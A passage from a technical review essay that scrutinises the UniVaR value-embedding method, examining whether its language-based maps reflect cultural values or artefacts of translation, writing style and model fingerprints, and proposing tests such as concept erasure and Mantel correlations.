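A better test would change a model's values and check whether its embedding moves accordingly. Cahyawijaya and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with Phi-2, a small model trained on English data. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were Chinese answers from ChatGLM and SeaLLM, and the rejected ones were in English.

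They then measured the distance from the centre of Phi-2's answers to the centres of the English and Chinese reference answers. Over 3,000 training steps, the distance to the English centre rose from 3.5 to 8.3 and the distance to the Chinese centre fell from 9.7 to 5.0, so Phi-2's answers ended up closer to the Chinese ones. Some of its recommendations also changed. When asked how important it is that friends and family can rely on it completely, Phi-2 at first answered "Not very important", and later wrote that friends and family should help each other.

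The training also changed how Phi-2 writes. One answer from late in training contains the phrase "promote the promotion of friendship", which reads like a clumsy translation. Both models that supplied the preferred answers had also supplied training data for UniVaR, so the encoder may have detected their style in Phi-2's answers. One way to test this would be to train another copy of Phi-2 on answers that come from the same two models but express the opposite values. If that copy moved just as far towards the Chinese reference, the shift would be mostly due to style.

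Prompting takes fewer resources than training. Researchers could instruct one chatbot to put duty first in some answers and leisure first in others, then check whether each answer's nearest neighbours follow the same instruction. But instructions can also affect wording, so answers might be neighbours because of similar wording rather than shared values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares a model's internal directions for the values it expresses by itself with those for values it expresses when prompted. Text produced with the prompted directions was less varied in all five languages tested. In English, 32% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 37% for the model's own values. To reduce this problem, researchers could give several chatbots the same instructions in different words and count only neighbours from a different chatbot.

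The opposite check would use different models trained to hold the same values. Liu and colleagues already have suitable models. For each of 49 values, they trained a separate copy of each of two Olmo and two Qwen models on 4,000 preference pairs. They also trained copies on written answers that express a single value. They used 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions to confirm that the training had worked.

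One could test this by taking an answer from an Olmo copy trained on a value such as honesty, removing all other Olmo answers from the comparison, and checking which value the nearest Qwen copies were trained on. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. An encoder that recognised only the model would do no better, since the correct match comes from a different model. Training data for one value might still have its own style, so the fairest comparison would be between an Olmo copy trained on preference pairs and a Qwen copy trained on written answers.

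Liu and colleagues also tried to cancel out style while using an ordinary sentence encoder. They had a model write answers for and against each value, then subtracted one set's embeddings from the other's, much as Kim and colleagues did to find value directions in HiVES. The subtraction largely removes writing habits common to both sets. The resulting vectors predicted the effects of training much better than embeddings of the values' descriptions did, but less well than the best vectors from the models' activations.

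Researchers can also judge a value space by what it predicts outside the test. In *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) had language models extract a list of written value descriptions from 10,000 human texts, then used it to compare essays by 12 models with essays by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. Their scores had a modest correlation, about 0.32, with the models' results on other tasks. Unlike UniVaR's 20.4%, this figure measures something other than recognising who wrote the text.

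## Removing traces of wording, translation and model

UniVaR's training loss has no term that penalises style, so its designers try to remove style from the data before training. Four kinds of trace could identify a source without revealing its values.

| Trace | Example | Step meant to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and wording of the question | words such as "overtime" and "colleague" | different questions in each view, and paraphrase |
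| Original language | Chinese characters | translation into English |
| Translationese, the marks that translation leaves in a text | word order carried over from Chinese | paraphrase |
| Model fingerprint, the habits that identify a particular model | a favourite opening, frequent lists | paraphrase |

Varying the questions works well for removing traces of topic, because the two views of a source usually cover different subjects. All sources in the same language also answer the same questions, so no topic is unique to one source. Traces of wording, translation and model are harder to remove.

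### The answers keep the models' own words

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues write in both the paper and the README for their code that they paraphrased the question-answer pairs, but the procedure in the paper's appendix paraphrases only the questions. Mixtral paraphrases each English question four times, NLLB-200 translates all five versions, and the models then answer them. The size of the dataset supports this reading, because four extra versions of every answer would have increased the training data from about 0.9 million pairs to about 4.5 million.

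Each model therefore answers every version of a question in its own style. If ChatGLM tends to begin by calling the decision personal, it can do so in all five answers about overtime, and the encoder then receives five examples of the habit instead of one.

NLLB-200 partly paraphrases the non-English answers when it translates them, because every English word comes from the model. The eight English sources in the training data aren't translated, so they are not even partly paraphrased. Any mark that NLLB-200 leaves on its output also helps the encoder separate them from the other sources.

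### What translation adds

Translation into English removes the original script and grammar, but its quality varies widely by language. On chrF++, which measures closeness to a human translation on a 100-point scale, NLLB-200 scores 71.3 from Portuguese and 33.9 from Quechua. Its next-lowest score is 55.1, from Japanese. A much larger version, with 54 billion parameters, scores only 34.6 from Quechua, so switching to it would hardly improve the Quechua translations.

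Quechua questions are also poorly translated, because NLLB-200 has a chrF++ score of only 26.7 from English into Quechua, compared with 69.4 into Portuguese. A Quechua answer may therefore respond to a garbled question and then lose more of its meaning when translated back into English. chrF++ counts shared words and letter sequences, so the even lower scores into Chinese (22.3) and Japanese (25.2) can't be compared reliably with those for languages written in alphabets.

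Of the 15 models, only ChatGPT answers in Quechua, Malay, Thai, Tagalog, Haitian Creole or Swahili. Recognising any of these six languages is therefore enough to identify it as the source.

The question alone may reveal the language of the answer. Cahyawijaya and colleagues translate whole question-answer pairs back into English, so the overtime question goes from English into Chinese and back. Every model that answers in Chinese receives the same Chinese question, so the same altered English version probably ends up in all the Chinese pairs. An encoder could learn to recognise that version, which contains no information about any model's values. Researchers could test for this by embedding the questions without answers and checking whether they cluster by language. They could prevent it without extra work by attaching the original English question to every translated answer.

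### Guessing the original language

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested for translationese with Europarl-ST, a collection of European Parliament speeches with transcripts and translations. They took English sentences, some original and some translated, and used a classifier to predict the original language from each encoder's embedding.

They ran the test in two formats. In one, the encoder received only the English sentence. In the other, it received a question and answer that imitated UniVaR's training data. The question asked for a paraphrase of a machine-translated sentence, and the answer was the English translation from the collection.

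| Encoder | Plain sentence | Question-answer form |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (a fixed vector for each word) | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 16.4% | 21.7% |
| BERT | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| XLM-R | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| UniVaR (λ = 5) | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| UniVaR (λ = 80) | 8.0% | 14.6% |

The paper gives no chance level, which depends on the number of languages. According to MLLP, the research group behind Europarl-ST, the collection had six languages at first and nine from version 1.1. Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not say which version they used. With six languages, five random guesses would include the right one 83% of the time, yet no encoder exceeded 73% with five guesses. Nine languages fit the results much better and put chance at 11.1% for one guess and 55.6% for five. If the researchers left English originals out of the question-answer format, chance there would be 12.5% for one guess.

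UniVaR therefore scores below chance on plain sentences. This can happen without an error, because a classifier with no useful signal tends to guess the languages most common in its training data, and those may make up less than a ninth of the test. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "Europarl-ST"* lists about 80 hours of English speeches for training and about 7 of Dutch, while the test sets have 3 to 6 hours each. The classifier probably found no usable trace of the original language in UniVaR's embeddings of plain sentences.

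In question-answer form, UniVaR's accuracy doubles to 17.1%, about one and a half times chance. All four versions of UniVaR score lower than the six sentence encoders, including the Nomic encoder from which UniVaR started, so training seems to have reduced its sensitivity to translationese. GloVe scores lower than every version of UniVaR on the first guess, but with five guesses GloVe scores 65.6% and UniVaR 63.2%. The paper's main text claims that UniVaR captures the least translationese, which is true for plain sentences but only partly true for question-answer form, the format in which people use the encoder.

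The question-answer format has a different layout from the plain sentences and also adds machine-translated text. UniVaR's training data contains a lot of machine-translated text, so the encoder may have learned to detect it. The plain sentences contain only the collection's own translations, which may have different traces from NLLB-200's translations. All nine languages are European, so the test also leaves out Chinese, Arabic and Quechua.

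A test with the encoder's real data would be more informative. Researchers could translate ChatGPT's English answers into Chinese and back with NLLB-200, then embed the original and translated versions. Apart from translation errors, both versions express the same values. If translation moved the embeddings halfway towards those of ChatGPT's real Chinese answers, translation alone could account for about half of the distance between the English and Chinese answers.

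### How well a fingerprint survives rewriting

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much rewriting hides a model's identity. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each answer. It was right about 97% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

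They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite every answer and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. So even if UniVaR's designers had paraphrased every answer, a strong encoder could probably still have recognised many of the models.

Word choice explains part of the original result. A classifier trained on answers with the words in random order was right 88.9% of the time. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Layout explains another part. A classifier given only headings, lists, bold text and similar formatting was right 73.1% of the time.

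Paraphrase and translation change most of the words, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in meaning. For example, they say ChatGPT tends towards detailed explanations and Claude towards short, direct ones. These are not obviously differences in values. A paraphrase can also preserve an answer's length and the order of its points, which a classifier can use to identify the model whatever the answer recommends.

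In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on more recent models. They compared one model from each of eight families, including Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 799 open-ended prompts. Guessing the model at random would be right 12.5% of the time. They stripped texts by cutting words from the beginning and end and removing formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

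| Text | All features combined | General-purpose embedding | Embedding minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 66.0% | 83.8% |
| Stripped | 67.0% | 50.9% | 69.4% |
| Paraphrased | 71.9% | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 55.9% | 41.9% | 59.4% |

These figures are lower than those of Sun and colleagues, but the task was harder because the classifier had to distinguish more models using far fewer examples. It was also a simple logistic regression rather than a fine-tuned large encoder. After both paraphrase and stripping, it still identified the right model more than four times as often as chance.

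For the last column, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This removes most of what the answers share, above all their topic, and raises accuracy on the original texts from 66.0% to 83.8%. UniVaR's varied questions also train the encoder to ignore topic, which makes fingerprints as well as values easier to detect.

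Accuracy also depended on the kind of prompt. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts correctly identified the model for 95.3% of answers to requests for arguments or advice, 87.8% of creative texts and 84.7% of explanations, but only 35.9% of rewrites of a given text. Modarres and colleagues suggest that tasks like rewriting leave a model less freedom in what to write and how. This could be another reason for UniVaR's low score on the ordinary instructions in LIMA. Values may contribute to the classifier's high accuracy on advice, but they are less likely to explain its high accuracy on creative writing.

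Some traces carry over from one language to another. A classifier trained on the embeddings of English answers identified the right model for 40.2% of Chinese answers, and for 59.1% after the researchers subtracted each prompt's average. Translating every answer into English would probably not remove habits that a model shows in both languages.

Neither study used UniVaR or restricted itself to value-eliciting questions, so neither shows how much UniVaR relies on fingerprints. They do show that an encoder can find fingerprints when its training rewards finding them. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites work by Suzuki and colleagues suggesting that randomness in training can give models distinct fingerprints even when they share training data. UniVaR's loss would push the embeddings of two such models apart even if the models gave the same advice for the same reasons.

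Some of the traces that identify a model, however, are judgments rather than style. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses how language models rate words on 14 scales. It separates agreement between models from each model's general bias, its own judgments of particular words, and random noise. Models differed in those judgments, and a model's unusual ratings on one scale were best predicted by its own unusual ratings on other scales. A filter that removed everything specific to a model would remove these judgments along with its habitual phrases.

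### The same pairing can teach style

Researchers who study authorship learn writing style with almost the same training as UniVaR, except that they match texts by author instead of by source. LUAR, an encoder from 2021, learns by matching sets of texts from the same author. Wegmann and colleagues (2022) also paired texts by author, and took some mismatched pairs from the same conversation so that topic alone would not reveal whether the authors matched.

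Authorship researchers describe what the matched texts share as style. UniVaR's designers describe it as values because the questions call for value judgments and because translation and paraphrase are supposed to remove the style. If some style remains, training can teach UniVaR style as well as values.

An authorship encoder such as LUAR would therefore make a good baseline for the source-identification test. Cahyawijaya and colleagues' baselines were all general-purpose encoders, and none was trained to recognise writers. If LUAR did about as well as UniVaR, UniVaR's score would be much weaker evidence that it captures values.

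### Rewriting every answer with one model

Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not report trying any of the stronger remedies on UniVaR. The simplest would be to have one language model rewrite every answer before training. At about 100 tokens per answer, this would mean generating some 90 million tokens, a modest job for a small open model. Researchers would also have to rewrite the answers of every new model they wanted to place on the map.

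Sun and colleagues' results suggest that paraphrasing an answer would not be enough to hide which model wrote it. Summaries hide the model better. The strictest summary would reduce each answer to a recommendation and its main reason in a fixed format, such as "Work overtime, because colleagues depend on you", which contains a value and little else. But this format would also discard how firmly the model made the recommendation and which other considerations it mentioned, and both can reflect values.

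The rewriting model may also change the values. If it turns "you must" into "you may want to", every source will look more respectful of the user's freedom. Researchers could check for this by repeating the work with a second rewriting model and comparing the two maps. Ye and colleagues take a related step by splitting texts into short statements of attitude, though they do not train an encoder on the statements.

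### Choosing mismatches from the same model or language

Another remedy is to choose mismatches for each batch that share a source language or a model. If all the views in a batch come from Chinese sources, recognising Chinese translationese doesn't lower the loss, and if they all come from Aya, neither does recognising Aya's habits.

Random batches rarely contain such comparisons. UniVaR's 42 training sources form 861 possible pairs. Of these, 131 share a model, 74 share a language, and the other 656 (76%) share neither. For most mismatches, the encoder can therefore tell the sources apart by a model's fingerprint, a trace of translation or both.

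Choosing mismatches by language would take almost no extra compute, but it would leave fewer mismatches to choose from. Only Aya answers in Japanese and Turkish, so its responses in those languages would have no usable mismatches. German has four sources, so in a batch of 64 German pairs, each pair would have about 16 mismatches from its own source, compared with 1.5 in an ordinary batch. The researchers would have to leave these same-source mismatches out of the loss.

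A more basic limit is that two different sources always differ in model, language or both. If mismatched texts come from sources that share a language, the model's fingerprint can still help tell them apart, and if the sources share a model, translationese can. As long as source labels define the matches, no choice of mismatches can remove both cues. HiVES has less of this problem because it matches texts that share a value label, whoever wrote them.

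### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to name the language from the embedding. Training then penalises the encoder when the adversary succeeds:

L = L_InfoNCE − γ L_adv

Here L_adv is the adversary's loss, which is high when it guesses badly, and γ sets how strongly L_adv affects L. The adversary updates its weights to lower L_adv, while the encoder updates its own to lower L.

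For UniVaR, the two parts of this loss conflict. Two views can share at most ln 42 (3.74 nats) of information, all of it through the identity of their source. If the encoder hid the language completely, it could keep at most 1.40 nats, the average uncertainty about which model wrote an answer when the language is known. If it hid the model instead, the limit would be 1.85 nats. Hiding the full source would leave nothing for the main loss to reward.

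Adversarial training also penalizes the encoder for anything that reveals the language, including real differences in values. If models answering in Chinese really do put the community first more often, the encoder has to hide that difference too. Researchers would need to train two networks at once and tune γ. They would then need to test the embedding with a newly trained classifier, because an encoder can defeat one adversary while leaving information that another can find.

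### Erasing a direction from finished embeddings

Concept erasure works on existing embeddings, so the encoder doesn't need retraining. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) explains that iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a classifier to predict the unwanted label and uses its weights to find the directions that reveal the label. INLP then removes those directions and repeats the process on what is left. The paper's own method instead treats the problem as a game in which one side chooses the directions to remove and the other trains the best linear classifier it can.

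*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that needs no rounds. It uses a formula to find the smallest change to the embeddings that stops every linear classifier from detecting the label, in the sense that none can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. If X is the embedding and C the label, both measured from their averages, the method looks for the matrix P that minimises

E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

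The condition requires every coordinate of the new embedding to have zero covariance with the label. In practice, this gives all languages the same average embedding. The solution is

P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W, with W = Σ_XX^(−1/2)

where Σ_XX is the covariance of the embedding with itself, Σ_XC is its covariance with the label, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the inverse. For 768 dimensions, an ordinary computer can do this quickly.

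The method can work very well. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used it to remove traces of language from general-purpose embeddings of Swiss court summaries. Given a summary in German or Italian, they searched for the summary of the same case in the other language. With the largest multilingual encoder they tested, the top result was correct 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. Erasers trained on one collection also did not harm performance on other standard tests.

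Court cases suit the method because each case appears in both languages, so its content depends little on the language. Cahyawijaya and colleagues, by contrast, assume that values differ between languages. Fan and colleagues warn that erasing a label can distort content that depends on it, and a small example shows how much.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first, v, is 1 for a community-first answer and −1 for a self-first one. The second, t, is a trace of translation, 1 for Chinese and −1 for English. Half the answers come from each language. Community-first answers make up 80% of the Chinese answers and 20% of the English ones. The correlation between v and t is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the formula changes each embedding from (v, t) to (v − 0.6t, 0).

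| Answer | Share of all answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, community-first | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Chinese, self-first | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| English, community-first | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| English, self-first | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Erasure removes both the trace of translation and the difference in values between the languages. The average of v was 0.6 in Chinese and −0.6 in English, and it is now 0 in both. Erasure also distorts comparisons between individual answers. Two community-first answers in different languages are now 1.2 apart, while the typical Chinese and English answers are 0.8 apart despite expressing opposite values.

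Some information about the language also remains. A linear classifier trained to lower its loss couldn't use the new first coordinate, because that coordinate has the same average in both languages. But LEACE's guarantee applies to the loss, not to accuracy. A simple rule that guesses Chinese for values above 0 and English for values below 0 still identifies the language of 80% of answers. A nearest-neighbour test, like the one behind UniVaR's main result, would identify it every time, because the four kinds of answer are still at four different points.

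Deleting t would keep the values intact, but it would not satisfy LEACE, which requires zero covariance with the label. The values really do differ between languages, so v would still have a correlation of 0.6 with the language. INLP does worse on this example. Its first round removes t, but v still predicts the language, so the second round removes v and leaves nothing.

If v and t were unrelated, the formula would delete t and leave v unchanged. Researchers could create that situation with the round-trip translations described above. They would translate ChatGPT's English answers into Chinese and back, label each text as original or translated, and calculate the eraser from these texts only. Both groups would express the same values, so the eraser would target the marks of translation. They could then apply it to real Chinese answers without forcing the two languages to have the same average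 values.

This would require little more than a translation run and a matrix calculation. It would not remove model fingerprints, and a round trip may leave different traces from a single translation out of Chinese. But any gap between English and Chinese that remained after the erasure would be better evidence of a difference in values than the gap in the original space.

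## Do the resulting maps show human cultures?

Leftover traces of translation matter so much because Cahyawijaya and colleagues interpret distances between languages as distances between cultures. Their main evidence is a map covering all 15 models and 25 languages. To make it, they encoded the question-answer pairs from their four test sets, reduced each embedding from 768 numbers to two, and plotted each pair as a dot coloured by language and model.

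### What UMAP keeps and what it loses

The reduction to two dimensions uses UMAP, a method that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced for plotting and preparing high-dimensional data. UMAP finds the nearest neighbours of every point i and gives each neighbour j a weight:

w_ij = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here d_ij is the distance between points i and j, ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each point. UMAP then arranges the points on a plane, pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart.

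The formula explains why UMAP shows groups well and distances poorly. A point's nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, whether it is 0.1 or 10 units away. Points outside the list of neighbours have no weight, however far away they are. If all the neighbours of the Korean answers are other Korean answers, the weights contain almost no information about whether the Korean group belongs beside the Japanese group or the Finnish one.

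Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, warn that analysts often use such plots to study relations between clusters, although the plots often misrepresent the distances between them. In an example from *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), UMAP kept three spheres separate and even exaggerated the gaps, but their relative positions differed from the original data and changed from one plot to another. The overall layout tends to reflect the starting positions of the points, according to *SQuadMDS* (2022), so two runs from different random starts will probably arrange the groups differently. (UMAP's standard software starts from a layout based on the neighbour weights, which preserves some of the large-scale order.)

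Maps of human groups have drawn criticism before. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) criticises a plot in a leading journal that showed racial groups as distinct clusters joined by curved paths. The curves and gaps probably came from the algorithm, not from genetic differences.

UniVaR's map is therefore reasonable evidence that answers group by language. It is much weaker evidence about which languages are close to each other, and the cultural interpretation depends on those distances.

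### The groups and the case for them

Answers in the same language mostly lie close together on the map, whichever model wrote them. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that the values in language models come largely from the culture of the language, and that language can stand in for culture. They single out English and three groups of languages.

| Languages | Proposed explanation | Quality of translation into English (chrF++) |
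|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Confucian and Buddhist values | 56.2, 55.1, 56.1 |
| German, French, Spanish | European values | 67.4, 68.1, 59.1 |
| Indonesian, Malay, Arabic | Islamic values | 67.3, 67.8, 65.8 |
| English, far from the other western European languages | Colonisation and mass immigration | Not translated |

They compare the result with the 2023 Inglehart–Welzel map, which also puts English-speaking societies in their own zone. That map covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023).

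Some evidence supports a cultural interpretation. The same pattern appears in all four question sets, so it doesn't depend on one questionnaire. The groups also form even though the training loss pushes ChatGLM's Chinese answers away from SeaLLM's. If these answers are still close together, they must have something in common that the training didn't remove.

Aya's and JAIS's answers vary little across languages, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute to the large amount of translated text in the models' training data. They add on their poster that such models seem less relevant to the regions where the languages are spoken. The low variation also suggests that traces of translation alone don't determine the map. If they did, Aya's languages should be as far apart as ChatGPT's, because NLLB-200 translated the answers of both models.

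However, a strong model fingerprint could also explain why Aya's answers stay similar across languages. JAIS answers only in Arabic and English, so its evidence comes from a single pair of languages.

### A likeness judged by eye

UniVaR's space contains no human answers. The comparison with the survey map is only visual, and the two maps have different kinds of axes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that Inglehart and Welzel found their axes by factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind many survey answers. Moving up their map means more secular values, whereas the vertical direction on a UMAP plot has no meaning.

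The maps match less well in detail than they do overall. The Inglehart–Welzel map puts Germany in Protestant Europe and France and Spain in Catholic Europe, whereas UniVaR's map puts German, French and Spanish in one group. East Asian countries also look less alike on some measures. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to score countries from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). China scores 2.55, and South Korea scores 3.33, which is much closer to Germany's 3.38 than to Japan's 4.07. How similar countries look therefore depends heavily on which values a researcher compares, though one scale cannot refute a grouping based on many values.

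Someone could also explain almost any group of three languages on the map by finding a shared religion, region, history or language family. The 25 languages form 300 pairs, and the three named groups account for nine of them. Indonesian and Malay are so closely related that their speakers can often understand each other, so Islam isn't needed to explain why they are close on the map. A better check would be to predict positions before looking at the map. If Islamic values bring Arabic and Indonesian together, Persian should be near them too, but Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not discuss where it falls.

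Translation artifacts could also produce some of these groups. English is the only language whose answers don't pass through NLLB-200, so it should stand apart regardless of its speakers' values. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have three of the four lowest translation scores, excluding Quechua, and awkward translations into English could group them together. Translation quality can't explain the whole map, though, because German and Indonesian have nearly the same score but fall in different groups.

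The amount of training text in each language may also affect the maps. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied how models internally represent seven kinds of human value in 16 languages. They found that unequal amounts of training text made value concepts inconsistent and distorted the relationships between languages. Two languages might therefore be close on a map because models learned both from little text.

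The results look different when researchers put people and models in the same space. Zhang and colleagues did this with Schwartz's ten values, using a distance that reflects both the centre and the spread of each group's answers. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the closest country, and about 92% of the squared distance came from differences between the centres. These distances were calculated in the original ten dimensions, so UMAP's distortions don't affect them. They suggest that two models can resemble each other, or differ, in ways that have little to do with any human population.

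### The paired examples

Cahyawijaya and colleagues published ten pairs of answers to show what distance means in practice. Five pairs come from sources that are far apart and are supposed to express different values, while the other five come from sources that are close and are supposed to express the same value. The poster describes this as a "strong correlation" between UniVaR distances and human values, but illustrates it with two pairs and gives no correlation coefficient.

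In one of those pairs, a user asks whether to get an experimental vaccine or wait. ChatGPT's Chinese answer recommends vaccination as soon as possible for anyone eligible. In English, ChatGPT replies that, as an AI assistant, it cannot give personalised medical advice and that the user should consult a professional. The researchers label the contrast as social responsibility versus freedom of choice.

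The English answer mostly declines to give advice and does not mention freedom of choice. This refusal may reflect how much safety training OpenAI did in each language. It could express a value, such as caution, but not the one in the label. The Chinese answer does not address the word "experimental", which the translation may have dropped. If so, the two answers respond to different questions.

Another pair of answers supports the researchers' interpretation better. On whether to seek help with a goal, SeaLLM's English answer recommends trying alone first because it builds confidence, while ChatGPT's Indonesian answer calls asking for help a wise step. The contrast between self-reliance and cooperation is recognisable, but the answers differ in both model and language, so the example cannot show that culture is the cause.

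Two pairs of sources appear on both the list of distant sources and the list of close ones. ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese are far apart in the vaccine example but close in the example where both condemn Hitler's crimes. SeaLLM in English and ChatGPT in Indonesian are far apart on seeking help and close on feeding homeless people. This makes sense if the distances are between individual answers, but the paper describes the models themselves as distant or close, and a pair of models can't be both. Without the distances, readers can't tell whether the examples follow from the map or were picked because the answers fit.

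A blind test would be more convincing. Researchers could draw pairs of answers at random from the whole range of distances and ask judges whether the two answers in each pair express the same values. The judges would not see the distances or the sources.

### Do models answer like the speakers of a language?

Recent studies compare models directly with survey respondents. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. They compared the answers in each language with those of people the survey had interviewed in that language. Distances between answers run from 0 to 1, and the baseline is the same model's answer in English.

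| Model | How far the language moved the answers | Change in closeness to speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 |

Changing the language changed the models' answers but hardly brought them closer to the speakers' answers. For three of the four models, it moved them slightly further away. Asking a model to predict how a person from a named country would answer worked better, with gains of 0.019 to 0.075. The models therefore encode some national differences that changing the language alone doesn't reveal. This is strong evidence against using language as a stand-in for culture, at least for these newer models and multiple-choice questions.

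Other studies also find that prompting a model in a language does not reliably produce the values of its speakers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* scored models directly on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. In every language tested, most answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, although some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. If UniVaR's map reproduced the survey map, the languages should be much more spread out on those axes. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese models on survey questions about morality, and in one condition the whole prompt was in Chinese. It concluded that American values persist in these models.

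*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested the effects of language and nationality separately in JEV, a model that returns probabilities for answer options without writing text. The model answered a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions, in English and Arabic, while playing matched Saudi and American characters. Its answers differed between the Saudi and American characters in the same direction as Hofstede's national scores. This difference was smaller in Arabic, mainly because of the language of the questions. Language and described nationality therefore had separate effects.

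Even a perfect match with a country's average would describe individual people there poorly. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4o could predict survey respondents' views. GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographic facts and 63.5% with 200 of the person's other views. A person's language is less informative than a full set of demographic facts, especially if it is Arabic, English or Spanish, whose speakers live in many societies.

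### Political answers in 16 languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing UniVaR's cultural claim with numbers, although they measured political slant instead of values. For each of 14 topics, they had 11 models each write ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones in each of 16 languages. They then trained a classifier on the passages for and against, and used it to measure where the neutral ones fell between the two sides.

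This design avoids some of UniVaR's problems. Nobody translated the answers, and each passage was compared only with others by the same model in the same language, so any habit they all share should largely cancel out. But the prompts were still translated, and a different translation might have given different results.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the model for 12%, though systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The pattern was also similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. These results support UniVaR's finding that different models have something in common when they answer in the same language.

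The maps do not support the cultural explanation. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the languages' positions with World Values Survey scores on 11 topics and found no significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests. The languages with the most similar patterns were Spanish and Russian, German and Portuguese, Hindi and Swahili, and Greek and Chinese. They also tried 330 reasonable ways of comparing the language groups with a list of civilisations. The median agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

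With only 16 languages, a single correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link with culture. About 86% of the variation across languages that the models shared depended on the topic, which suggests a problem for any map that gives each language one position. Responses in a language might lean one way on immigration and the other way on public transport, and averaging over topics would hide both.

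### A numerical test for UniVaR

An outside group could replace the visual comparison with a calculation, using the code that Cahyawijaya and colleagues released and the World Values Survey's spreadsheet of data for its cultural map. ChatGPT is the best model to start with because it is the only one that answers in all 25 languages. Using it alone would keep differences between models out of the result.

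For each language a, researchers would compute the centre μ_a of ChatGPT's answers in the original 768 dimensions. They would also compute a human position h_a, the average survey score of people interviewed in that language. Each pair of languages then has two distances:

D_U(a, b) = ‖μ_a − μ_b‖ and D_H(a, b) = ‖h_a − h_b‖

If the space reflects human cultures, the two sets of distances should correlate. Each language appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. A Mantel test addresses this by shuffling the language labels in one set thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled distances correlate at least as strongly as the real ones.

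Translation needs its own set of distances, D_T. Researchers could measure these between the centres of ChatGPT's English answers after a round trip through each language. A partial correlation would then show how much agreement with the survey remains after taking translation into account:

r_UH·T = (r_UH − r_UT × r_HT) / √((1 − r_UT²)(1 − r_HT²))

Suppose UniVaR's distances correlate at 0.5 with the survey distances and 0.7 with the translation distances, and the survey and translation distances correlate at 0.6. The partial correlation between UniVaR and the survey, controlling for translation, is then only 0.14. The visible resemblance between the two maps would be mostly due to translation. If the partial correlation stayed near 0.5, the cultural interpretation would have much better support than it has now. Repeating the calculation for each topic would show whether the average result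 holds across topics.

### What moved in Phi-2?

Phi-2 seems to offer more direct evidence, because its position on the map changed as Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained it to prefer Chinese answers from ChatGLM and SeaLLM. The answers published for each stage help to show whether its values or its style changed.

| Training steps | Distance to English reference | Distance to Chinese reference | Answer on whether friends and family can rely on it |
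|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 9.72 | "Not very important" |
| 1,000 | 3.79 | 9.46 | Very important that they can rely on it completely |
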